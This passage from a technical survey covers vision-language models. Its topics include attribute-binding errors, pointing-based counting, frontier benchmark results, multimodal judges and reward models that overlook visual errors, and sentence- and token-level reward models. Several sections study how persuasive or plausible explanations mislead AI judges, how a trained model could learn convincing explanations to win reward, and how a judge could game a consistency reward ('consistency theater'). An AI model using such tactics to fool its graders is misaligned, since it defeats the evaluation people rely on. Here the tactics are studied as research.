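Outside this format, the training did little. The largest gain on true-or-false statements about spatial relations was about 3 points. On CompHall, only LLaVA-NeXT improved significantly, by 6.9 points. LLaVA-1.5 improved more without the image than with it, and the image stopped contributing to its spatial answers. It also became more likely to say that absent objects were present. The hard negatives had no measurable effect on LLaVA-1.5's CompHall score, since ordinary training on the correct answers alone did about as well.

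Developers often justify such training by saying that binding errors contribute to hallucination. Chodavarapu looked for this link in 200 images by comparing each model's CompHall accuracy on an image with how often LLaVA-1.5 misreported which objects were in it. The correlation was about −0.05, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.09. There were only a few questions per image, so the comparison could have missed a weak link, but a moderate one is unlikely. Training that stops a model from swapping colours may therefore not reduce how often it reports objects that aren't there.

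### Interference between objects that share features

A model might call a large red mug blue when it stands beside a blue plate, and neither a shortage of tokens nor a prior explains this error. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from other errors by which wrong colour the model gives. The error is a misbinding if the colour belongs to a neighbouring object of the same kind, and a hallucination if no object in the group has that colour.

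CompHall's results offer some support for misbinding. On colour questions under one prompt, 62 to 77% of the wrong answers were the near negative, usually another object's colour, compared with 50% for an even split. However, the difference was statistically significant for only one of three models, and some of CompHall's other near negatives attracted errors even when the image was grey.

Attribute binding is part of what psychologists call the binding problem, and people have trouble with it too. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) draws on a long line of research showing that people who must judge a crowded scene at a glance sometimes combine the colour of one object with the shape of another. Given more time, they avoid this mistake by attending to one object at a time.

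A leading explanation is based on how the brain represents objects. In a compositional code, a red T and a red L share the same representation of "red". This sharing makes new combinations easy to recognise, but it can also cause interference between objects seen together. A conjunctive code prevents this interference by giving every combination its own representation, so each new combination requires a new one.

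Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses a compositional or a conjunctive code for colour and shape. They showed it one coloured letter at a time, in four colours and four shapes, at 81 positions. For each of the 16 combinations, they averaged the vectors of the patches containing the letter, then measured how similar the combinations were to one another. A red T should resemble a red L more than it resembles a blue L if the code is compositional, but should be equally unlike both if it is conjunctive.

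The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The second correlation is fairly high partly because every combination matches itself in both patterns. The corresponding correlations were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma-3-12B.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-VL images of 50 letters and asked it to find one, such as a green T. About a third of the other letters shared its colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The model attended more to letters that shared a feature with the target than to the others. The researchers conclude that interference from objects with shared features causes binding errors. The attention pattern fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because it doesn't show whether attending elsewhere would have changed the model's answers.

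Separating the objects tests for interference more directly. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which VLMs had to describe one cell of a grid puzzle. They made significantly fewer errors when given the grid as separate images. This result is consistent with interference, but using separate images may also have given each cell more tokens.

### Pointing as serial attention

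If interference is the problem, a model might avoid it as people do, by dealing with objects one at a time. Molmo, a family of open VLMs, learned to do something like this by writing the coordinates of each object in turn before giving a count. Its training rewarded correct text but did not constrain attention, so the model could have produced the coordinates without focusing on single objects.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found that while Molmo-7B wrote an object's coordinates, its attention centred on that object, and the match was closest in layer 19. To test whether the attention determined the coordinates, they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. The model then tended to write the second object's coordinates. This effect also peaked in layer 19, where it came from a small set of attention heads that they call search heads.

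The same intervention showed how Molmo tracks its position in the sequence when counting. Swapping in the pattern for a later object made the model continue from there and skip the objects in between. Swapping in the pattern for an earlier object did not make it start again from that point, which suggests that it keeps a record of what it has already counted. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Blocking their attention to the image sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while blocking that of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

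One experiment compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL to count coloured shapes. The first version learned to give the number directly, and the second learned to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before giving the total. Both trained on images with up to ten objects and then had to count 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the listing version still did well. The 0% somewhat overstates the difference in vision, since a model trained only to answer with numbers up to ten may be unable to answer "eleven" whatever it sees.

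A second task avoids this weakness because the answer is always true or false. The models were trained to detect a target letter in images with at most one target among 50 letters, then tested on images with several copies of the target. Extra copies should make the task easier. The pointing version did well, but the direct version did worse than it had with a single target, which suggests it had learned a statistical shortcut.

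Accuracy was lower when the model wrote dots instead of coordinates, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Accuracy was also lower when the model described each object before locating it, which suggests that locating an object first helps the model pick up the right features.

Pointing worked less well with photographs. It still helped with larger counts, but both versions had difficulty even with the numbers they had trained on. Haputhanthri and colleagues call their result a proof of principle. A program wrote the pointing examples for each task, an approach they consider impractical for visual questions in general. They suggest reinforcement learning instead, and some developers already reward models for correct boxes or points.

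### The strongest models of late 2026

The experiments on tokens and attention required access to a model's internals, so they used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Researchers can judge frontier models only by their answers. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 55 benchmarks.

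| | GPT-6 Astra | Five other models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |

Near-chance accuracy on questions about left and right is thus a failing of small open models. On standard tests, the best frontier model reasons about positions in a flat image as well as people do. Counting and fine distinctions remain harder. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools improved Astra's counting with little overhead. The method was the familiar one of pointing to each object and then counting them.

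The gap between small and large models is less consistent in tests of hallucination. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song et al., 2026) reports separate error rates for existence, attributes and relations. GPT-5.2 made errors on 23% of attribute questions, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on 46%. Their error rates on relations were much closer, at 28.5% and 34.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on relations, with 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the other three, with 37%.

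Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *HumanSightBench* to find what frontier models still get wrong. They kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly and it could not be answered from the text alone. They then removed questions that models already answered reliably, leaving 2,876. A model gets credit if any of its three attempts is right.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Three open models |
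|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 65.6% | 63.9% | 24.0–42.2% |
| Counting | 27.5% | 22.9% | 4.6–13.0% |
| Colour | 65.4% | 69.2% | 25.6–35.3% |
| Orientation and viewpoint | 56.5% | 56.5% | 18.5–38.9% |

Because Su and colleagues selected for difficulty, these scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The people tested could also zoom in on the images. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Small size does not fully explain the low scores, since one of the open models has 235 billion parameters and scored 32.4% overall.

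Smaller tests also show that counting is a weak point. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students wrote questions that chatbots had got wrong in late 2025. The highest score by a later model on the 21 visual counting questions was 57%. On PerceptionBench, which tests perceptual skills separately, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4% on counting, 62.1% on attributes and 69.7% on relations, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026).

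Language priors also persist in frontier models. In one HumanSightBench picture, a jagged speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read them as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts, and so did three other leading models. Another picture is crowded with coloured rings, 106 of which match a marked one. Astra counted 56, 78 and 121 matching rings in its three attempts.

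## Why reward models and AI judges overlook visual errors

A judge can misread a colour or a small object, like any other VLM. The answer it evaluates often includes an explanation, and it can assess the fluency, length and logic of that text without using the picture. If these assessments match people's preferences often enough, the judge does well on benchmarks even though it would accept a caption that calls a red mug blue.

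### Measuring how much a judge uses the image

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, give a formal definition of the failure. A judge receives a prompt p and two responses, R_A and R_B, along with any images that belong to them, and produces scores s_A and s_B. Its visual grounding has failed if it picks the better response more often than chance and yet

P(s_A, s_B | p, R_A, R_B, images) ≈ P(s_A, s_B | p, R_A, R_B)

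In other words, removing the images hardly changes the scores.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler measure, the judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The judges chose between two answers to a question about an image, and a choice counted as correct if it matched people's choice. The table shows the results on two benchmarks.

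| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

A small gap in accuracy doesn't quite meet the formal definition, because a judge could change many verdicts when the image is removed and gain as many correct ones as it loses. Many of the pairs may also be easy to rank from the text alone.

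A more direct test is to edit the image so that the correct verdict reverses, for example by turning the red mug blue, and check whether the judge's verdict reverses too. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that a judge may keep its verdict either because it ignores the image or because it cannot detect the edit. Both kinds of judge get the same low score, but the first needs training to use the image and the second needs better vision.

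### Text that stands in for looking

Zou and colleagues found that judges favour the more informative answer, the one that adds more facts, explanations or examples to a minimal reply. In one of their cases, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the photograph doesn't show the name. The other answer gave an invented name and the detail that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, yet when asked the question directly, the same model replied that the name could not be determined.

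To provide a measure of bias toward more informative answers, GPT-4o labelled the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the other one. It still reached 66% overall because only 32% of the benchmark's pairs were of the second kind. With equal numbers of each, it would score about 56%. Using GPT-4o as both labeller and judge may exaggerate its own bias, but three judges from other developers had gaps of 41 to 60 points between the two kinds of pair.

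Informative answers tend to be longer, and judges are known to favour longer answers. When Zou and colleagues kept only answer pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of the bias.

One remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into a reference and compare the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where the more informative answer was the worse one, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A simpler version, in which the judge wrote its own reference answer from scratch, slightly reduced overall accuracy because the judge rejected correct details that its answer had left out.

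Reward models trained on preference pairs also learn to rely on text. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models from the VLM InternVL2-8B, each on a different preference dataset, and repeated the training with the images removed. On new pairs from the dataset each was trained on, the text-only reward models were on average 1.2 points less accurate than those trained with images.

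On the POVID dataset, a reward model given no images chose correctly 99.5% of the time. POVID's rejected responses are correct answers with inserted hallucinations, which often describe things the question didn't ask about. A reward model can learn to penalise such digressions without checking whether they are true. Editing a correct text to make it wrong can thus leave clues in the wording, as it did in the caption benchmarks that models could solve without images.

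These cues failed on other datasets. The ordinary reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. Li and colleagues also found that these models, despite receiving the images, were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the unfamiliar pairs that the text-only reward model ranked correctly than on those it ranked incorrectly. Balancing the lengths of good and bad responses did little to remove the cues. Giving more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model gets wrong worked better, raising average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to 78.5%.

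### Misreading the image or following the response

Park and colleagues use the term perceptual judgment bias for a judge's failure to score a visually wrong response below a correct one. They distinguish two causes. The judge may misperceive the image, or it may perceive the image correctly but still accept the response's incorrect description.

To separate misperception from following the response, the researchers gave each judge a correct response and a copy with only its visual details changed. They also asked the judge the underlying question directly. When a judge ranked the pair wrongly, they counted the error as misperception if it also answered the question wrongly, and as following the response if it answered correctly. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all comparisons.

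| Judge | Misperceived the image | Followed the response | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Flex-Judge, a VLM trained as a judge, made more than half of their judging errors on questions they answered correctly when asked directly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the true share of errors made despite correct perception is probably somewhat lower. Even so, a better image encoder alone would leave many of these errors in place.

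Perception-Judge is Park and colleagues' own model, which they trained from Flex-Judge. Its training data, the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset, start from correct responses in an existing preference dataset. A language model writes two worse versions of each. The first changes a visual detail such as a colour, a count or a position but keeps the reasoning intact. The second also damages the reasoning. An automatic check compares the edited answers with the known correct one and discards edits that failed to change the intended detail. For the mug photograph and the question "What colour is the object on the left?", the three responses might be:

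1. Correct: "The mug is on the left. The mug is red, so the answer is red."
2. Visual error: "The mug is on the left. The mug is blue, so the answer is blue."
3. Visual and reasoning errors: "The mug is on the left. The mug is blue, so the answer is green."

The judge has to rank the responses in that order. Untrained judges reject the third response with an accuracy above 80%, because its text contradicts itself. Their accuracy is more than 10 points lower on the second, which they can refute only by checking the image.

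Training uses GRPO, with the judge's verdicts as the outputs. A verdict in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is 1 for the correct order and falls by a third for each pair of responses in the wrong order:

reward = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order) / 3

A completely reversed ranking therefore scores 0. The judge gets partial credit for a partly correct ranking, so GRPO can learn from a group in which no verdict is perfect, as long as some are better than others. One drawback is that ranking the visually wrong response above the correct one lowers the reward by a third, the same as swapping the two wrong responses, although the first mistake is the one that matters for perceptual bias.

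Training reduced the total error from 23.5% to 14.3% and lowered both kinds of error. The test used the same sort of edited response as the training data, so it may overstate the judge's improvement. The gains were smaller on ordinary responses, where the judge's agreement with people on pairs with a clear preference rose from 62.3% to 64.5%.

An ablation suggests that the edited responses contributed only a little to this broader improvement. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples in three ways and measured how well its scores correlated with human ones. The correlation rose from 0.404 before this training to 0.454 with ordinary preference pairs, 0.458 with pairs of edited responses, and 0.476 with edited responses and the ranking reward. Training on ordinary pairs was enough to produce most of the gain. The edited responses may matter more for visual errors, which this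 correlation does not measure separately.

### How explanations lower the bar for acceptance

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied only the explanation shown with an answer, whereas Park and colleagues changed the answer itself. Their benchmark, JUPE, has a main set of 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and also wrote the explanations. Fourteen judges then saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation, and gave one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two lower verdicts count as rejection.

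| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Each of the three kinds of explanation made judges much more likely to accept a wrong answer. When an explanation was added, judges accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". This change is hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% because the judges also stopped rejecting some correct answers.

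The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, from flattery to threats, but on average they misled judges no more than a plain justification did. How rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how much it misled judges.

Cai and colleagues interpret the shift with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. In this model, each answer gives the judge a noisy impression of correctness, and the judge accepts the answer if the impression clears a bar. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers make. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and C the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

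d′ = z(W) − z(C) and c = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. The averages in the table give:

| | z(W) | z(C) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.19 | −0.73 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | −0.53 | −1.15 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The threshold for accepting an answer drops by 0.38, while the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly changes. Cai and colleagues found similar shifts when they calculated them separately for each judge. On average, the threshold fell by 0.39 to 0.45 and d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. The d′ estimates are imprecise, however. With plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to 0.26, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

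The effect on training depends largely on whether the judge becomes equally lenient toward all outputs. In GRPO, an equal bonus for every explained answer would cancel out. But if more plausible explanations earned a larger bonus, the difference would remain, and the VLM would learn to write convincing explanations. Even an equal bonus does not cancel out when developers use a judge's verdicts to filter data or report a model's accuracy.

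Two controls indicate that the explanation's content matters, not just its presence. Filler text about "key visual elements" that supported no particular answer made judges slightly stricter. An explanation taken from another question made them much stricter, raising their threshold by 0.95 on average.

The judges were still using the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank one for 11 of them, the gap between how often they rejected wrong and correct answers shrank from 16.7 to 5.6 points without explanations, and from 12.9 to 7.5 with plain justifications. These judges therefore don't meet Kumar and colleagues' definition of a complete failure. But supporting text can outweigh the image, even on easy questions. On 70 questions that the judges themselves answered with 93% accuracy, persuasive explanations reduced rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. This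 fits Park and colleagues' finding that judges often follow a response even when it contradicts their own perception.

Judges rejected even fewer wrong answers when the image was marked. In a separate test on everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those with a plain explanation. The figure fell to 50.3% when Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. The box correctly enclosed that object, which was not what the question asked for, but pointing to something real can make a wrong answer look verified.

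On the main set, explanations did not make two of the judges accept more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 63.5 to 67.7% with them. It became slightly stricter with any explanation, by about the same amount for vacuous and plausible ones. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected only 28.1% without explanations and 34.4 to 39.3% with them. Its discriminability improved with the vacuous explanation as well as the plausible ones, so the information in the explanations cannot be the whole reason. On the everyday scenes, Luna's rejection rate fell from 75.0% to about 70% with explanations, while Gemini's stayed within 2 points of its rate without them.

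Both resistant judges are commercial models, and the effect was generally larger in open models, which lost about 20 points on average. Stronger judges may therefore be less vulnerable, although GPT-5.4 still lost 7 to 8 points. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may understate what those models can do. The effect persisted when six open judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

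Changing the instructions helped little. Cai and colleagues added one sentence at a time to the prompt of ten judges, which had rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations and 24.4% with persuasive ones:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% |
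| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% |

Most of the gain from the best instruction came from two small Gemma models, which each improved by more than 20 points. The other eight judges improved by about 2 points on average. With the same instruction, the smallest Gemma model rejected 45.4% of correct answers, up from 30.7%. Here again, telling a judge to be conservative mainly makes it stricter rather than better at detecting visual errors.

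### Describing the image before scoring

Kumar and colleagues place part of the blame on the order in which a judge writes. Earlier studies found that a VLM pays less attention to the image as its output grows longer, and a judge that reasons first gives its scores at the very end. Their judge, MJ1, therefore has to write down what it sees at the start. It works through five stages:

1. Observation: it describes the images, for example "a red mug to the left of a blue plate".
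2. Claims: it lists the checkable claims in each response, such as "the mug is blue".
3. Verification: it marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its observations.
4. Evaluation: it compares the responses on criteria for the task, such as accuracy and completeness.
5. Scoring: it gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties.

Prompting Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to follow this sequence, without any training, raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on comparisons of edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 comparisons, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 1.7-point gain on visual reasoning could be chance. The gain was larger on edited images, which depend more on close visual comparison.

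The method can fail at its first stage. If the model mistakenly writes "a blue mug" among its observations, verification will confirm the wrong claim. The method therefore helps much less with judges that misperceive the image than with judges that neglect what they can see.

Kumar and colleagues then trained the judge with GRPO. The judge receives a small reward for correct formatting, a reward of 1 for preferring the response that people preferred, and a reward of 1 for consistency. To measure consistency, a program swaps the two responses in the input and swaps their labels throughout the judge's observations, claims and verification. It deletes the evaluation and scores, and the judge writes them again. The judge should still prefer the same response, which now has the other label. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the judge chose response A about twice as often as response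 B, although the correct answers were balanced. Afterwards, it chose the two nearly equally often.

The swap tests directly for bias towards a position. Kumar and colleagues checked whether consistency under the swap also reflects use of the image by measuring it in the untrained model with real images, with images shuffled between examples and with a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with real images and lowest with shuffled ones. With a blank square, the model invented observations that sometimes happened to match the responses. With a shuffled image, it described the wrong scene, so its observations conflicted with both responses. Accuracy was close to chance in both cases. Consistency therefore depended on the image in the untrained model, but these controls can't show whether training on the reward strengthened that dependence or taught the model to be consistent without using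 the image.

The trained judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 58.5% for the base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its training also included about 70,000 preference examples and a reward for agreeing with their labels, so the gain cannot be attributed to the consistency reward alone.

Kumar and colleagues concede that a model could in principle earn the consistency reward by producing observations that fit together but have nothing to do with the image. They call this "consistency theater" and consider it difficult, because the model has to commit to its observations before it writes the claims and scores. A judge with a text bias can earn the reward more easily. If it always prefers the more informative response, its preference follows that response when the labels change, so it earns the full consistency reward every time. Only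 the reward for correct verdicts penalises such a judge, and only on training pairs where the more informative response is the wrong choice.

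## Reward models that mark errors in sentences and tokens

A judge that detects a wrong colour still gives little guidance if it reports only one score for the whole caption. Suppose a VLM describes the mug photograph in ten sentences, about 200 tokens, and its only mistake is calling the mug blue. The credit problem is that, with a holistic reward, GRPO penalises all 200 tokens for that one word.

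Training on many captions solves part of the problem. "Blue" appears more often in low-scoring captions, so its penalties add up, while rewards and penalties on harmless words tend to cancel out. But this takes many samples, and in long captions many other errors vary at the same time. *ViGoR* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) argues that labelling has a similar difficulty, because a single score for a caption with both right and wrong sentences is ambiguous for both the annotator and the reward model trained on it. Researchers have therefore collected labels on smaller and smaller pieces of text.

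### Human labels on segments and sentences

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) introduced M-HalDetect, an early dataset of this kind. The VLM InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators then marked segments of the descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis" (subjective interpretation), with a further label for unclear cases.

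To build a reward model, Gunjal and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP's word-predicting layer with a classifier and trained it to give the right label at the last token of each segment or sentence. When it only had to separate inaccurate text from the rest, the segment version was right 83.9% of the time and the sentence version 79.2%. However, the segment version has to know where each segment ends, and a new description doesn't come with that information. They therefore used a sentence version to select outputs, with the score

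score = −(1/n) × Σ log p_j

where n is the number of sentences and p_j is the estimated probability that sentence j contains no hallucination. Lower is better. InstructBLIP wrote 64 descriptions of an image, and a program kept the one with the lowest score. In a human evaluation on 50 images, this raised the share of accurate words from 71% to 87%, leaving out analysis. The error rate thus fell by 55%. The worst-scoring of the 64 descriptions was only 53% accurate. The same reward model also helped other VLMs: choosing the best of 16 outputs raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy from 48% to 71% and LLaVA's from 81% to 83%.

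Averaging over sentences lets safe sentences offset an error. A three-sentence caption with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.61, where lower is better. Adding seven safe sentences at 0.9 improves the score to 0.26 without removing the error. Picking the best of 64 captions also doesn't solve the credit problem, because it compares only whole descriptions and doesn't change the model's weights. It also takes 64 times as much computation per caption. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this extra computation by training the model on the segment labels with a version of DPO.

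Yan and colleagues had fifteen annotators label 15,440 LLaVA captions sentence by sentence, which took about three weeks. For each faulty sentence, the annotators chose the type of error from a list that included invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations. They also noted what the caption had left out. The reward model, another copy of LLaVA, reads the image and the caption up to a given sentence and assesses that sentence in words.

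ViGoR adds a reward that needs no annotators. A language tool picks out the nouns in a caption, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in text, searches the image for each one. An object it finds earns a positive score, and one it can't find incurs a penalty. The check covers only objects. The caption "a blue mug to the left of a red plate" would get full marks if the detector found a mug and a plate, even if their colors or positions were wrong.

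LLaVA then wrote five captions for each of about 25,600 images, and a program kept the one with the smallest combined penalty from the two rewards. In the only step that acts on part of a caption, the program deleted any sentence that named an object judged missing from the image. LLaVA then trained on the remaining text.

Yan and colleagues compared sentence-level with holistic feedback on MME, a benchmark of short factual questions. LLaVA scored 960 before training, 1,027 with a holistic reward model and 1,309 with the sentence-level one. The holistic model was trained to reject any caption with at least one wrong sentence, and a single label is crude for a long text. The comparison may also be unfair, because the sentence-level score of 1,309.3 is identical to the score of the complete system, which includes an automatic reward from a detector. If the holistic version lacked that reward,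 part of the gap is due to the detector.

The detector was useful. GPT-4V ranked captions from four versions of the model, with 1 as the best. The version trained with the automatic reward alone had an average rank of 2.24, the one trained with human feedback alone 2.55, and the one trained with both 1.97. GPT-4V also preferred the automatic-reward version on attributes, which the detector cannot check. But it gave that version almost the same average rank, between 2.25 and 2.30, on six of seven criteria, so its ranking on attributes probably reflects a general impression of the captions.

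### A separate reward for each kind of error

Both of these projects paid people to find errors. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, used AI models instead and trained separate reward models for object existence, attributes and relations. They split LLaVA's descriptions of 3,500 images into sub-sentences, from which ChatGPT extracted simple facts of each kind, such as "There is a mug" or "The mug is blue". LLaVA-1.5 then compared each fact with the image. If it rejected any fact in a sub-sentence, the whole sub-sentence counted as having an error of that kind.

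Each reward model learned to predict these labels at the last token of a sub-sentence. During PPO training, the reward at token t is

r_t = − Σ_l Σ_i 1(t = T_i) × w_l × r_l^i

The index l runs over the three kinds of error, and i runs over the sub-sentences. T_i is the position of the last token of sub-sentence i, and the indicator 1(t = T_i) is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The weight w_l sets the size of the penalty for an error of kind l, and r_l^i is 1 if the reward model detects such an error in sub-sentence i.

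Take the caption "A blue mug is to the left of a red plate, and there is a spoon", with all weights set to 1. If a kind of error counts as 0 where a sub-sentence contains no facts of that kind, the rewards are:

| Last token | Object error | Attribute error | Relation error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plate" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "spoon" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Every other token gets 0. The model receives separate penalties for the colours and the spoon, but the colour penalty falls on "plate", so PPO still has to attribute it to "blue" and "red" rather than "left". The penalty is also no larger for two wrong colours than for one.

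The formula only subtracts points, so text that makes no claims about the image gets the best possible reward, zero. The trained model's captions were less than a third as long as the original LLaVA's, although a version of LLaVA trained on human preferences wrote equally short ones.

Jing and Du removed one reward model at a time and also tested a single coarse reward model trained on AI labels. FaithScore measures the share of facts in a caption that the image supports. The last column gives the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions.

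| Training | FaithScore | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three reward models | 91.2 | 36% |
| Without relations | 90.3 | 44% |
| Without attributes | 90.3 | 45% |
| Without objects | 89.9 | 56% |
| One coarse reward model | 89.5 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 67% |

Leaving out objects hurt results the most. With 96 questions, the difference between 36% and 44% is about eight answers, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The ablation gives only overall scores, so it can't confirm that the attribute model reduced attribute errors in particular. The advantage over the coarse reward model is larger, but the two versions differ in how often they give a reward and in whether they separate kinds of error, and either difference could explain it.

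### Labels for every token

Labelling each token shows which words in a sentence are wrong. Marking every token by hand would be slow, so Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, made wrong captions from correct ones. They started with captions written by people and captions that a language model had assembled from human answers about an image. Llama-3.1-70B then introduced one small error of a chosen kind without seeing the image. The eight kinds included colours, swapped attributes, counts, spatial relations and small objects. Another prompt checked that the edit was of the intended kind and not just a paraphrase. A program then compared the two texts and labelled the changed tokens as wrong. For example, if the edit turns "a red mug to the left of a blue plate" into "a blue mug to the left of a red plate", "blue" and "red" are labelled wrong and the other words correct.

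Fu and colleagues built the reward model TLDR by replacing a VLM's word-predicting layer with one that estimates the probability that each token is correct. They trained one version from PaliGemma-3B and another from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. For comparison, they trained "naive" reward models on the same data but with a single label per response.

TLDR labelled 98.6% of tokens correctly with PaliGemma and 98.9% with Llama. These figures are less impressive than they look, because more than 95% of the tokens were correct to begin with, and a model that approved everything would also score above 95%. Average precision on the wrong tokens, which reflects how well the model ranks them above correct ones, was 41.3 and 45.7 out of 100. At judging whole responses, TLDR was slightly better than the naive model, at 83.1% against 81.1% with PaliGemma and 88.2% against 86.7% with Llama. The PaliGemma results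 varied by kind of error:

| Kind of error | One label per response | One label per token |
|---|---|---|
| Object identity | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| Swapped attributes | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Counting | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| Small objects | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| Spatial relations | 74.1% | 60.2% |

Fu and colleagues suspect that TLDR did worse on the last two because it rejects a response if it rejects any single token. This rule makes longer texts more likely to be wrongly rejected. A detector that wrongly flagged one correct token in a thousand, independently of the others, would reject 18% of flawless 200-token captions. Training the connector between vision and language also mattered. When they froze it and trained only the language model, accuracy on spatial relations fell to 51.8%, barely better than guessing.

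A VLM corrects errors better when the prompt shows where they are. GPT-4V captioned 800 Winoground images, and TLDR flagged 25 of the captions. When the prompt listed the suspicious words, GPT-4V revised 21 captions, and human annotators judged 12 of them better, 7 about the same and 2 worse. When the prompt asked only for corrections, GPT-4V revised 15 captions and improved 2. Across GPT-4V and two other models, 27 of 60 flagged captions improved when the prompt listed the suspicious words, compared with 8 when it did not.

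Highlighting errors also helps people correct captions faster. Three annotators averaged 32.8 seconds per machine-written caption with TLDR's marks and 110.7 seconds with only a verdict on the whole caption. Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the corrections. In a check of captions from three VLMs, TLDR missed errors in about 9 to 10% of sentences, and an annotator who looks mainly at highlighted words may overlook such errors.

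Fu and colleagues present TLDR as a basis for reinforcement learning, but they did not use its token scores as rewards in such training.

### Penalising wrong claims during reinforcement learning

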